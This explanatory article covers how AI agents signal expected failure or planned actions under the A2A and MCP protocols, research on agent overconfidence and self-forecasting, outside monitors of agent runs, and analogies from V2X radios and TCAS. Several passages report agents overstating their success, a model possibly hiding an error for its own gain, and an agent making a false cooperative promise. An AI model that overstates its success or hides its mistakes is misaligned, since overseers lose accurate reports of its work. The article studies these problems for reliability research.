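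The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats every agent as opaque, meaning that agents can collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies have good reasons to want this, since an agent's plans could reveal its owner's suppliers, prices or methods. But an intention signal reports a plan, so A2A's standard messages have no dedicated place for one.

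### The life of a task

In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client. It may be an orchestrator, which hands tasks to several agents and collects their results. The agent that receives the request can answer a simple question directly or create a task and report on it. A task is always in one of nine states, which are a placeholder for "unknown" and the eight listed below.

| State | What it tells the client | Can the task continue? |
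|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, once the client replies |
| Auth required | The agent needs authentication to proceed | Yes, once it has it |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | No |
| Canceled | The task stopped before it was complete | No |
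| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | No |

The "rejected" state comes closest to an advance failure signal. An agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it decides it can't or won't proceed. But rejection ends the task, and no state lets an agent report, say, a 40% chance of failure while it continues working.

According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a status can also include a message and a timestamp. The agent can write anything in the message, including a warning, and can attach custom data. The standard has no field for an expected failure, falling confidence or an action the agent is about to take.

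Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that other agents read before sending it work, which lists skills that the agent "is likely to succeed at". This is a forecast of the agent's usual performance, and it does not change when a particular task starts to go badly.

A2A also gives an agent no way to withdraw a result. A finished task cannot restart, and any later change requires a new task, according to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*. This keeps records tidy by tying each result to one request. But only the client can start a task, so an agent that discovers a mistake an hour after reporting "completed" has to wait for the client to contact it again.

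### Who receives the updates

By default, the agent sends the client nothing until the task ends or the agent needs something from the client. To get updates sooner, the client can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open and receive each update as it happens, or give the agent a web address for sending updates.

Several clients can follow the same task, and the agent must send the same updates in the same order over each open connection. The specification calls this broadcasting, but it reaches a much narrower audience than a car's hazard message, because a subscriber must already know the task's identifier and have permission to see it. If a client lacks that permission, the agent must not reveal that the task exists.

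Early warnings are also the part of an update most likely to get lost. A client that reconnects after a network fault receives the task's current state, so it will learn if the task has failed. But it may miss messages sent while it was disconnected, and the agent does not have to store them. Under the specification, messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information".

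### A flight to Helsinki

A2A's guide describes a trip in which one task books a flight to Helsinki. Separate tasks to book a hotel and a snowmobile ride depend on the flight, and a spa reservation depends on the hotel. Suppose an orchestrator delegates the flight booking to another company's agent and keeps a connection open.

| Minute | Inside the flight agent | State the orchestrator sees |
|---|---|---|
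| 0 | Receives the request and starts searching | Submitted, then working |
| 1 | Finds a suitable flight with two seats left | Working |
| 2 | Estimates a 60% chance that the seats will sell out before it can pay | Working |
| 3 | Needs the traveller's passport number | Input required |
| 5 | Receives the number and prepares to buy a non-refundable ticket | Working |
| 6 | Finds that the seats have gone and nothing else fits the budget | Failed |

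The orchestrator learns from the changes of state what the agent is doing, what it needs and how the task ended. They don't cover the likely failure at minute 2 or the planned purchase at minute 5. The agent could mention either in a text message, but A2A does not require it to.

How much a warning at minute 2 helps depends on what the orchestrator does while it waits. A2A's guide describes starting a dependent task once the task it relies on is complete. An orchestrator that works this way will not have booked the hotel when the flight fails, so it loses only a few minutes.

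To save time, an orchestrator might book a non-refundable €150 hotel room while the flight agent is still working. If the flight booking has a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss is €7.50, which may be worth paying if the hotel is nearly full. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is €90. A warning from the flight agent would let the orchestrator wait when the flight becomes doubtful and book the hotel early otherwise.

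Advance notice of the purchase could prevent a different kind of loss, such as a ticket for the wrong week. The orchestrator can ask the agent to cancel the task, but the request may arrive after the agent has paid. The agent can instead enter the "input required" state and ask for approval. That is safer than announcing the purchase and going ahead, but it delays the booking until somebody answers, and the seats may sell out while the agent waits.

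The hotel agent receives these updates only if someone has set it up to follow the flight task. If the orchestrator crashes at minute 5, the flight agent's failure report may not reach anyone who can cancel the room.

### Progress, cancellation and errors in MCP

The flight agent might use MCP to search an airline's timetable or make a payment. MCP's messages mostly go back to the program that made the request.

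To receive progress reports, the program includes a token in its request. The tool's server may then send a number, an optional total and a short message. The Model Context Protocol documentation requires the number to rise with every report, which suits a file download better than an uncertain search. A tool that must redo half its work cannot lower the number, so it has to explain the setback in the message or increase the total.

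Cancellation goes the other way, from the program to the server. In one example from the Model Context Protocol developer guide, a tool with 100 steps checks before each step whether the caller has cancelled. If one step were a payment, a cancellation arriving during that step would not stop the payment.

MCP separates errors according to who can fix them. A protocol error, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist, usually needs a change to the software. A tool error contains advice that a language model can act on. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool rejects a departure date with a message stating that the date must be in the future and giving today's date, so the model can correct the request. This failure signal is useful even though it comes after the attempt has failed.

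MCP has an optional tasks extension for slow tools, with states much like A2A's, but "failed" means something different there. A task in the MCP extension has failed only if the request itself broke down at the protocol level. If the airline's tool runs normally and returns an error because the flight is full, the task is "completed" and the error is inside the result. An agent that copied this state into its A2A report would report a completed booking when it had no ticket.

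The extension also drops progress reports, so a client following a long task sees its state but not how far along it is. As a form of timeout, a server can give a task a lifetime, and the client may treat the task as unusable if its state has not changed by the time that lifetime ends.

A July 2026 revision of MCP removed "ping", a message for checking whether the other end still responds (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also removed the option of resuming a broken stream of replies, so if the connection breaks during a request, the program has to send the request again under a new number.

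This recreates the problem that HTTP/2's shutdown notice was designed to solve. If the connection breaks just after the flight agent asks to buy a ticket, repeating the request might buy a second one. The tasks extension helps because the server must store a task before it sends back the task's identifier. A program that has received and saved the identifier can check on the purchase after a crash.

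### Labels for what a tool might do

MCP's nearest equivalent to an intention signal is a set of labels called tool annotations. They indicate whether a tool changes anything, whether the change could be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. By default, a program should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes and that repeating a call is unsafe.

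The labels are only hints, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project tells programs not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server. They also describe the tool rather than the particular call, so a payment tool has the same label whether it is about to spend €20 or €2,000. The project says an interest group on annotations lists as an open question whether MCP should add labels that change from one call to the next. Such a label could mark the €2,000 purchase as irreversible before it happened.

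### The Ripple Effect Protocol

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents share something more informative than a plan. Each agent would also describe how its decision would change if conditions changed. The researchers, who work at MIT, the affiliated Project Iceberg and the network equipment company Cisco, call these descriptions sensitivities.

In the paper's example, a business in a supply chain orders 120 units. It would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and five fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. These possible changes are its sensitivity. A supplier that receives only the order has to guess whether next week's will be similar. If it also receives the sensitivity, it can prepare for an order of 135 if it sees demand rising.

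Agents communicate in rounds:

1. Each agent collects its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity, based on its private constraints and a few shared quantities, such as a target stock level.
3. Software combines the neighbours' sensitivities and adjusts the agent's copy of those quantities.
4. If the whole group must agree on one value, such as a meeting time, the software takes the median of all the copies.

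The adjustment in the third step follows the rule

new value = old value − *η* × *g*

where *g* is the combined signal from the neighbours and *η* sets how far each round can move the value. If the sensitivities are numbers, *g* can be a weighted average. If they are text, a language model reads them and produces the adjustment. Information can spread through the group this way even though agents exchange messages only with their neighbours.

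Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations. In the comparison runs, agents sent one another their decisions and reasoning in ordinary language, which A2A already allows.

| Test | Task | Comparison | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer Game | Four businesses in a chain order stock after customer demand doubles | Total cost of $7,300; more than ten rounds to settle | Total cost of $4,251; three to four rounds to settle |
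| Fishbanks | Twelve companies share a fishery for eight seasons | Fish stocks collapse quickly; companies lose 2.5% | Sustainability 25.2% better; fish population health 28.9% better |
| Movie Scheduling | Twenty people agree on a time and price | At most 35% agree | 70–75% agree |

The Beer Game is the clearest example of how sensitivities could help. Each business sees only its own stock and the orders from its immediate customer, and deliveries take time. A small rise in sales can lead each business to order more than it needs, so the swings in orders grow along the supply chain. If a retailer tells its suppliers that a rise is temporary, they have a reason not to overreact.

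Purely numerical sensitivities achieved about 86% of the text version's saving, with a total cost of $4,680. A short message with a few numbers may therefore be nearly as useful as a paragraph, and software can process it without a language model.

The headline claim is a 41–100% improvement over A2A. The 41% matches the fall in cost in the Beer Game, and the 100% matches the doubling of agreement in Movie Scheduling. The reported gains in Fishbanks were smaller, at 16–29%. The protocol also only delayed the collapse of the fish stocks, keeping the fishery above the researchers' viability threshold for two more seasons.

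The experiments probably make the protocol look better than it is. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, with replies limited to 300 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Current models might coordinate better through ordinary messages, which would reduce the protocol's advantage. Each result also comes from only three to five runs.

The runs also differed in more than the kind of message. The Ripple Effect Protocol gives agents both sensitivities and shared quantities that software updates for them, while agents in the comparison runs had to interpret their neighbours' messages unaided. If the same software had summarised those messages too, the experiment would have shown how much the sensitivities themselves contributed.

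The researchers also assumed that agents cooperate honestly and act in sync. But a fishing company might promise to fish less if others do, then send out its whole fleet. An agent could use a sensitivity to announce that it will stop ordering if it loses its data feed. None of the tests included an agent that broke down, so they do not show whether other agents would prepare for this.

### Adding messages to existing protocols

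Developers can already build failure or intention signals into A2A by defining extensions, which can add structured data, new operations or extra requirements for the task states. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both A2A and MCP, cites an extension that lets shops exchange checkout data with agents. A similar extension could carry a failure estimate or a notice of an irreversible action.

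| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would tell other agents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple Effect Protocol | Researchers at MIT and Cisco | How a decision would change under other conditions | Tested in simulation |
| Labels that change with each call | Under discussion in an MCP interest group | What a tool is likely to do this time | Open question |
| A2A extension for warnings | Any developer could define one | Whatever the two sides agree on | Mechanism exists |

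An extension helps only if both agents support it. A developer can make it compulsory, but their agent must then turn away clients that lack it and lose their business. If it is optional, many clients will ignore it. Carmakers face a similar problem with V2X radios, although software is much cheaper to update than a car. Two developers could also define incompatible versions. One might use 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of success, and the other an 80% chance of failure.

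### The case against new message types

Without any new standard, an A2A agent can already write that the last two seats on a flight may sell out before it can pay. Unlike a number alone, this message includes the reason for the doubt. A language-model orchestrator can read it and decide whether to look for another flight.

Reading such messages can take a lot of computation. If 200 agents each send a 100-token update every ten seconds, the orchestrator has to process 120,000 tokens a minute. A numerical field would let ordinary software filter out the routine updates. Sending the messages takes comparatively little time. In Chopra and colleagues' test with 200 agents, exchanging sensitivities took 3% of the running time, the language models took 38%, and waiting took the other 59%.

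More warnings mean more false alarms, even if agents estimate their chances of failure correctly. MCP's documentation already recommends limiting progress reports to prevent flooding. A numerical estimate has little value unless the agent can judge its own chances of failure, and different models may give different numbers for the same risk.

Missing messages may not be the main problem. In the study of 456 failed runs described earlier, agents mishandled the evidence they had far more often than they failed to pass information on clearly. Chopra and colleagues describe another fault, in which two agents keep handing a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm it. A limit on the number of handovers would break that loop, but a confidence score would not.

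Developers of both protocols also have reason to keep them small. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that adding every industry's rules to the core of A2A would make it harder to implement and slower to improve. MCP's developers moved tasks from the core to an extension so they could change the design as people gained experience with it.

These objections are strongest against a running confidence score, which would produce many updates that few clients could interpret. They are weaker against a notice that an agent is about to do something irreversible, because such notices are rare and the agent's software can generate them from the tool call without needing the model to estimate its chance of success.

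The case for a correction message is even stronger. Suppose the flight agent reports "completed" and discovers ten minutes later that it booked the wrong week. By then the orchestrator may have booked the hotel, the snowmobile and the spa for the same wrong dates. A message withdrawing the result would let the orchestrator cancel all three while refunds are still available. The large majority of tasks need no correction, so they would require no extra message.

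## Whether an agent can foresee its own failure

The flight agent could withdraw a wrong booking only if it discovered the mistake, and it could warn in advance only if it detected that it was about to make one. A drone can easily detect a coming failure when its battery is low, but a language model that has misread a date may not detect its error, because the part that misread the date also has to catch the mistake.

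### Faults with a gauge

Suppose a drone has 60 watt-hours of energy left and uses 400 watts in flight, so it can fly for nine more minutes. Suppose also that its base is normally six minutes away, but a headwind doubles the journey to 12. The drone can work out from its ground speed that it will not get home, and it can announce this nine minutes before the battery runs out.

Falling brake pressure is similarly easy to detect, since the car only has to compare a reading with a limit. A camera that stops sending images is even easier to detect. In all these cases, the component that detects the fault is separate from the one that is failing. The method doesn't work when the instrument itself is wrong, as with the car whose position estimate has drifted by one lane.

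An agent has no direct measure of its own errors of judgement. If an agent booking a flight reads 03/06 as 6 March when the traveller meant 3 June, it can search, compare prices and pay without getting an error message. Asking the same model to check the date may only repeat the misreading. Comparing the ticket with the traveller's calendar would reveal the mistake.

### Calibration and discrimination

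An agent's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. To measure the error, researchers usually group forecasts into bands, such as 70–80%, and compare the average forecast in each band with the actual success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band:

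error = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |average forecast − success rate|

where *n* is the number of forecasts in a band and *N* is the total.

A forecast can have a low error and still not be useful. An agent that completes 35% of its tasks and forecasts 35% for every one has an error of zero, but its forecasts don't show which tasks will fail. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate completed tasks from failed ones. They usually report it as AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen completed task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

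For failure signals, poor discrimination is a worse problem than consistent bias. Receivers can correct forecasts that are always 30 points too high by subtracting 30, but they can't correct forecasts that are the same whether the agent goes on to succeed or fail.

### Forecasts before and during the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

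In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and charged $1 if it failed, and the model had a 50% chance of being offered a task it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as failures accumulated, and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. It had become more cautious, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

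*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 longer software tasks that each required changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
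| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not make the models better at telling failed tasks from successful ones. It may have made them worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. An agent that sent a failure signal only when its forecast fell below 70% would therefore have missed most failures.

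Doubts that arose during the work were no more helpful for predicting failure. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but its forecasts fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. GPT just lowered its forecasts in general and got no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at picking out failures, though again the sample was small.

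In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise a hopeless task in time to save money. They replayed recorded runs to five leading models and asked at each step how much more of the budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. On failed runs, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. The models usually called it impossible only in the last fifth.

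In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for late warnings. They had five models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure they tracked during a run, including confidence, exceeded 0.60.

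The researchers attribute much of this to changes of direction. In one run, a model had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% after it changed its search terms and found the right person. An alarm set to go off below 60% would have interrupted a successful run. On the benchmark that included this question, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

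Li and colleagues' strong result at the end of a research task is hard to reconcile with Kaddour and colleagues' weak one for finished code. One possible reason is that a model can compare a researched answer with the clues in the question, while code may fail in situations the reviewer never considers. The methods also differed, since Li and colleagues asked the working agent itself. Even a forecast at the end can be useful, because an orchestrator could reject a doubtful answer or restart the task before booking anything that depends on it.

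These studies used models from 2024 to 2026. Newer models may forecast their failures better, but greater general ability does not guarantee it. On the short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

### Training a model to report on itself

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the outcome of simulated household tasks. At every step, the model stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Its reward for the forecast was based on

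1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% earns 0.79 on average and a forecast of 90% earns only 0.43. The model maximises this reward by stating the true probability.

Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%, depending on the version of the reward. The model improved less at distinguishing steps that would lead to success from those that would not. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

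Hathidara had the model attempt each task several times, which separates knowing that a task is hard from knowing that an attempt is going wrong. After training, the model was better at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. The exception was a set of text adventure games, where it improved at this in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Predicting failure from the first step could help an orchestrator choose a different agent at the start, but it would be less useful for reporting that a promising attempt had begun to fail.

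OpenAI has trained a model to admit mistakes after making them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to disclose, when asked, any violations of its instructions or policies in its latest response. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as an early proof of concept in which the model also reports unintended shortcuts.

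These confessions could supply the correction message that A2A lacks. But eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that when confessions failed, the cause was typically genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not recognised. A model might also hide an error for its own gain, but even an honest model cannot confess to misreading a date if it has not noticed the mistake.

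### Predictors that read the record from outside

Another program can monitor the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and issue a warning itself. It checks for signs that an agent is still running but going wrong, unlike a failure detector that counts missed heartbeats.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to read a group of agents' work step by step. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the step and agent responsible. Each failed run in the training data had a label for its "decisive error", meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The researchers planted some of these errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

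*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed only records of whether past runs succeeded. Its program converts each step into a short description of the action and its result, then updates a risk score based on all the steps so far. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on successful runs alone, so it reacts to unusual behaviour. He also wrote fixed tests that recalculate an agent's stated total from the data it received and check whether it made every required tool call.

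| Predictor | Failed runs caught | Sound runs with a false alarm | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | At least 59.5%, with the exact step identified | 2.4% | Ideally at the decisive error |
| PrefixGuard | 56–93%, depending on the benchmark | Target of 10% | With 15–39% of the run left, on average |
| Dubey's monitor | 54% | 17% | During the run |
| Dubey's fixed checks | 60% from totals; 96% with required calls included | 0 of 63 runs | Mostly once there is an answer to check |

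The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that an outside program can catch more than half of failures, sometimes with few false alarms. PrefixGuard also warned earlier than the older methods its developers tested, which raised alarms with only 3–12% of the run left.

Observing an agent from outside is not enough by itself to detect its failures reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without their special training. It identified the exact step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of sound ones.

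Predictors may also need retraining for each new agent. When Dubey calibrated his monitor on one model and applied it to another doing matched tasks, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. The fixed checks worked on both models without changes, but they need something definite to check. They can recalculate an expense total but not judge whether a marketing plan is good.

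How early any predictor can warn of a failure depends on when the evidence appears. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had a language model reread failed runs and rate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. The signs of failure were few and tended to come late, so a predictor that reads only the record of a run would often have little evidence to use early on.

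### How many alarms are right

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks and fail at 5% of them. A predictor flags 80% of the 50 failures and 10% of the 950 successes. That makes 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are right. That share would be much higher if failures were more common.

| Tasks that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
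| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

This makes it risky to judge a predictor by the share of its alarms that were correct in a laboratory test. Researchers often choose difficult tasks, and the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study failed 65–78% of their tasks. A company is more likely to delegate work that its agents usually complete.

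At a 5% failure rate, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every failure. If the predictor flagged all 50 failures, 34% of its alarms would be right. If it still missed ten but wrongly flagged only 5% of sound tasks, 46% would be right. If it matched AgentForesight, which caught 59.5% of failures and wrongly flagged 2.4% of sound tasks, about 57% would be right.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how much it costs to check an alarm. Suppose each failure costs €20 and checking an alarm always prevents it. If a person checks each alarm for €10, checking all 135 costs €1,350 and saves €800, so ignoring them would be cheaper. An automatic check at €0.10 per alarm costs €13.50 and saves the same €800. The human check also becomes worthwhile if 20% of tasks fail, because checking the resulting 240 alarms costs €2,400 and saves €3,200.

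Responding to a predicted failure can also ruin work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor with an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever it predicted failure, the agent's last action was undone or a warning was added. With these interruptions, one model's success rate on a set of research questions fell by about 26 percentage points.

If *p* is the share of tasks that would fail without interruption, *r* the share of those that interruption rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins, then

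change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Interruption therefore helps only if *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). In a trial on household tasks, the researchers estimated *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%, which gives a threshold of about 82%. The agent failed 89% of its tasks, so interruption helped slightly. If it had failed only half of them, with the same *r* and *d*, interruption would have lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points.

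The damage is smaller when the alarm only postpones a step that is hard to reverse, such as the €150 hotel booking. It can also be small when the alarm is precise. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last point at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check it had failed, and let it try again. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent retried without being told. The success rate over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, and the method used about one extra model call per run. It made no correct run worse, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs.

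## Whether receivers act better when they are told

A false alarm does harm when it interrupts an agent that was about to succeed. True warnings can also do harm, because a driver who usually hears about accidents ahead may take a blank display to mean the road is clear, and drive less carefully.

### How true warnings can make a road less safe

Gould and Brown built a mathematical model of this effect in 2022. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) corrected one of the model's equations. Each driver in the model drives either carefully or carelessly. Some have a V2X radio, which can display a warning after the system detects an accident.

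| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | Adoption: the share of drivers with a radio | 0 to 1 |
| *q*(*y*) | Chance that the system detects an accident | 0.9√*y* |
| *β* | Chance that it displays an accident it has detected | Chosen by the designer |
| *p*(*z*) | Accident probability when a share *z* of drivers are careless | 0.05 + 0.20√*z* |
| *r* | Cost of having been careless if there is an accident | 3.35 |

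A careful driver loses 1, for needless caution, if there is no accident. If the probability of an accident is *P*, carelessness has the lower expected loss when *rP* is less than 1 − *P*, that is, when *P* is below 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). With *r* = 3.35, this threshold is 0.230.

Without radios, the accident probability would be 0.25 if every driver were careless. That is above the threshold, so some would switch to driving carefully. If every driver were careful, the probability would be 0.05, and some would switch to driving carelessly. It settles at 0.230, with about 81% of drivers careless.

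Now suppose everyone has a radio and the designer sets *β* at 0.35. An accident leads to a warning with probability 0.9 × 0.35, or 0.315. Drivers who see no warning therefore put the risk at only about 17%. That is below the threshold, so the careful minority relaxes and everyone drives carelessly. A warning makes everyone careful, but one is showing only 7.4% of the time, so the accident probability is

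0.926 × 0.25 + 0.074 × 0.05 = 0.235

This is slightly worse than having no radios. If the system displays every accident it detects (*β* = 1), a warning shows 19% of the time and the probability falls to 0.212. With everyone equipped, the system has to display about half of the accidents it detects to match a road without radios. The worst choice is to display about 9% of them, which raises the probability to 0.246.

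The harm comes entirely from how drivers react when they see no warning. If 81% of them stayed careless in that case, as before, the system with *β* = 0.35 would reduce the accident probability to 0.218.

Gould and Brown's original model averages the number of careless drivers over times with and without a warning, then calculates a single accident probability from that average. Liu and colleagues correct this by calculating the probability for each case and then averaging the two. The results differ unless *p* is a straight line. In this example, the original equation would give 0.242 and 0.228, while the corrected one gives 0.235 and 0.212, so the paradox remains after the correction.

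Liu and colleagues also prove that if the designer chooses the best *β* at each level of adoption, the accident probability never rises as more drivers get radios. The best choice is always to display either every detected accident or none. In the example, displaying every detected accident is better than displaying none only once about 79% of drivers have radios. Below that level, full warnings make drivers with radios safer, but drivers without them respond to the safer road by taking less care, and the accident probability stays at 0.230.

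The theorem guarantees that extra radios do no harm, but not that they help. In the example, warnings can reduce accidents only if *r* is below 3.8, however good the detection. If accidents are worse for drivers than that, drivers already take enough care without warnings to keep the risk lower than the warning system could. Real accident probabilities are much smaller than 0.25, which raises this limit. If universal carelessness led to an accident one time in 1,000, warnings could help with *r* as high as almost 1,000.

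The model assumes that the system never sends a false alarm and that self-interested drivers know all the probabilities. Real drivers probably don't calculate what a blank display implies, least of all in Europe, where so few cars have a radio. But software could. If an automated car adjusts its speed to the estimated risk, its designers have to decide whether the absence of a warning should lower the estimate. The model also leaves out drivers who brake for hazards that don't concern them, the main worry of Sun and colleagues.

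### How often pilots follow a resolution advisory

A TCAS resolution advisory (RA) tells a trained pilot to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical speed, so it leaves the receiver much less to work out than a hazard message does. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen still descended when their RA told them to climb. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined how often pilots respond incorrectly, using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace that covered over nine million flight hours.

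Aircraft transponders report each resolution advisory (RA) to ground radar. The analysts took the first RA in each encounter, kept those that lasted at least eight seconds, and compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the RA required. Pilots followed 38% of the 1,032 RAs the analysts could assess, responded too weakly to 24%, flew in the opposite direction in 34%, and overreacted to 5%.

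Most of the alarming 34% figure comes from how the analysts measured responses. About two-thirds of the RAs told a climbing or descending crew to level off. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the first results, said that crews flying these RAs in the opposite direction had increased their vertical speed, but many were in fact still reducing it.

Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 ft per minute and receives an RA to level off. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and stopping the climb at a quarter of *g* then takes another 4.3 seconds. Eight seconds after the RA, a pilot who follows this timing exactly is still climbing at about 650 ft per minute. A method based only on the direction of travel can count this as an opposite response.

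The analysts therefore added a second method, which looks at how the vertical speed has changed since the RA and allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It classed 55% of responses as correct, 31% as weak, 9% as no response and only 1% as opposite. It showed a crew moving the wrong way after only one of 759 instructions to level off.

| Measure | RAs covered | Opposite responses |
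|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel after 8 seconds | All types | 34% |
| Direction of travel after 12 seconds | All types lasting that long | 17% |
| Direction of travel after 16 seconds | All types lasting that long | 11% |
| Direction of travel after 8 seconds | Climb | 18% |
| Direction of travel after 8 seconds | Descend | 6% |
| Change in vertical speed after 8 seconds | All types | 1% |
| Pilots' own answers | All types | 6% |

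FlightGlobal reported that the study's first edition put opposite responses to climb and descend RAs at up to 22%. The closest figure in the revised edition is 21%, or nine of the 42 climb RAs that lasted at least 16 seconds. The second method puts opposite responses to climb and descend RAs at about 3%. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the first method overcounts them, but say that only data recorded on board could show whether it does.

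The last row of the table comes from a survey of 3,800 pilots in 95 countries by Eurocontrol and IATA, the airlines' trade association. Pilots said they did not follow 15% of RAs, according to Eurocontrol's summary of the results, *TCAS RA Not Followed*. Under the radar study's first method, pilots responded too weakly or in the opposite direction to 58%, but a pilot who climbed too slowly would probably remember having followed the RA. If weak responses count as following, pilots ignored or opposed about 10% of RAs under the study's second method, which is close to the 15% they reported in the survey.

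The most reliable negative finding is that pilots correctly followed only about a third of resolution advisories to climb or descend, even under the more forgiving method. These advisories usually require a larger change of course, and about 40% of responses to them were weak. Overall, airline crews responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 40% for business jet crews.

### Why trained pilots hold back

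In the survey, the main reason for not following an RA, given in 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. These crews may have been looking at the wrong aircraft. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international associations of controllers and pilots, warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display.

Pilots' seeing the other aircraft cannot fully explain the poor compliance, because compliance was no better at high altitude, where crews are less likely to spot another aircraft in time. By the first method, pilots reached the required climb rate within eight seconds in only four of 28 climb RAs above 29,000 ft. Thin air may be part of the reason, since an aircraft near its ceiling has little spare power to climb.

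Pilots also get little practice with real RAs. The radar data contained one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. It would probably be an instruction to level off, and many of these occur when the aircraft were going to level off 1,000 ft apart anyway. A pilot could easily conclude from experience that RAs are seldom urgent.

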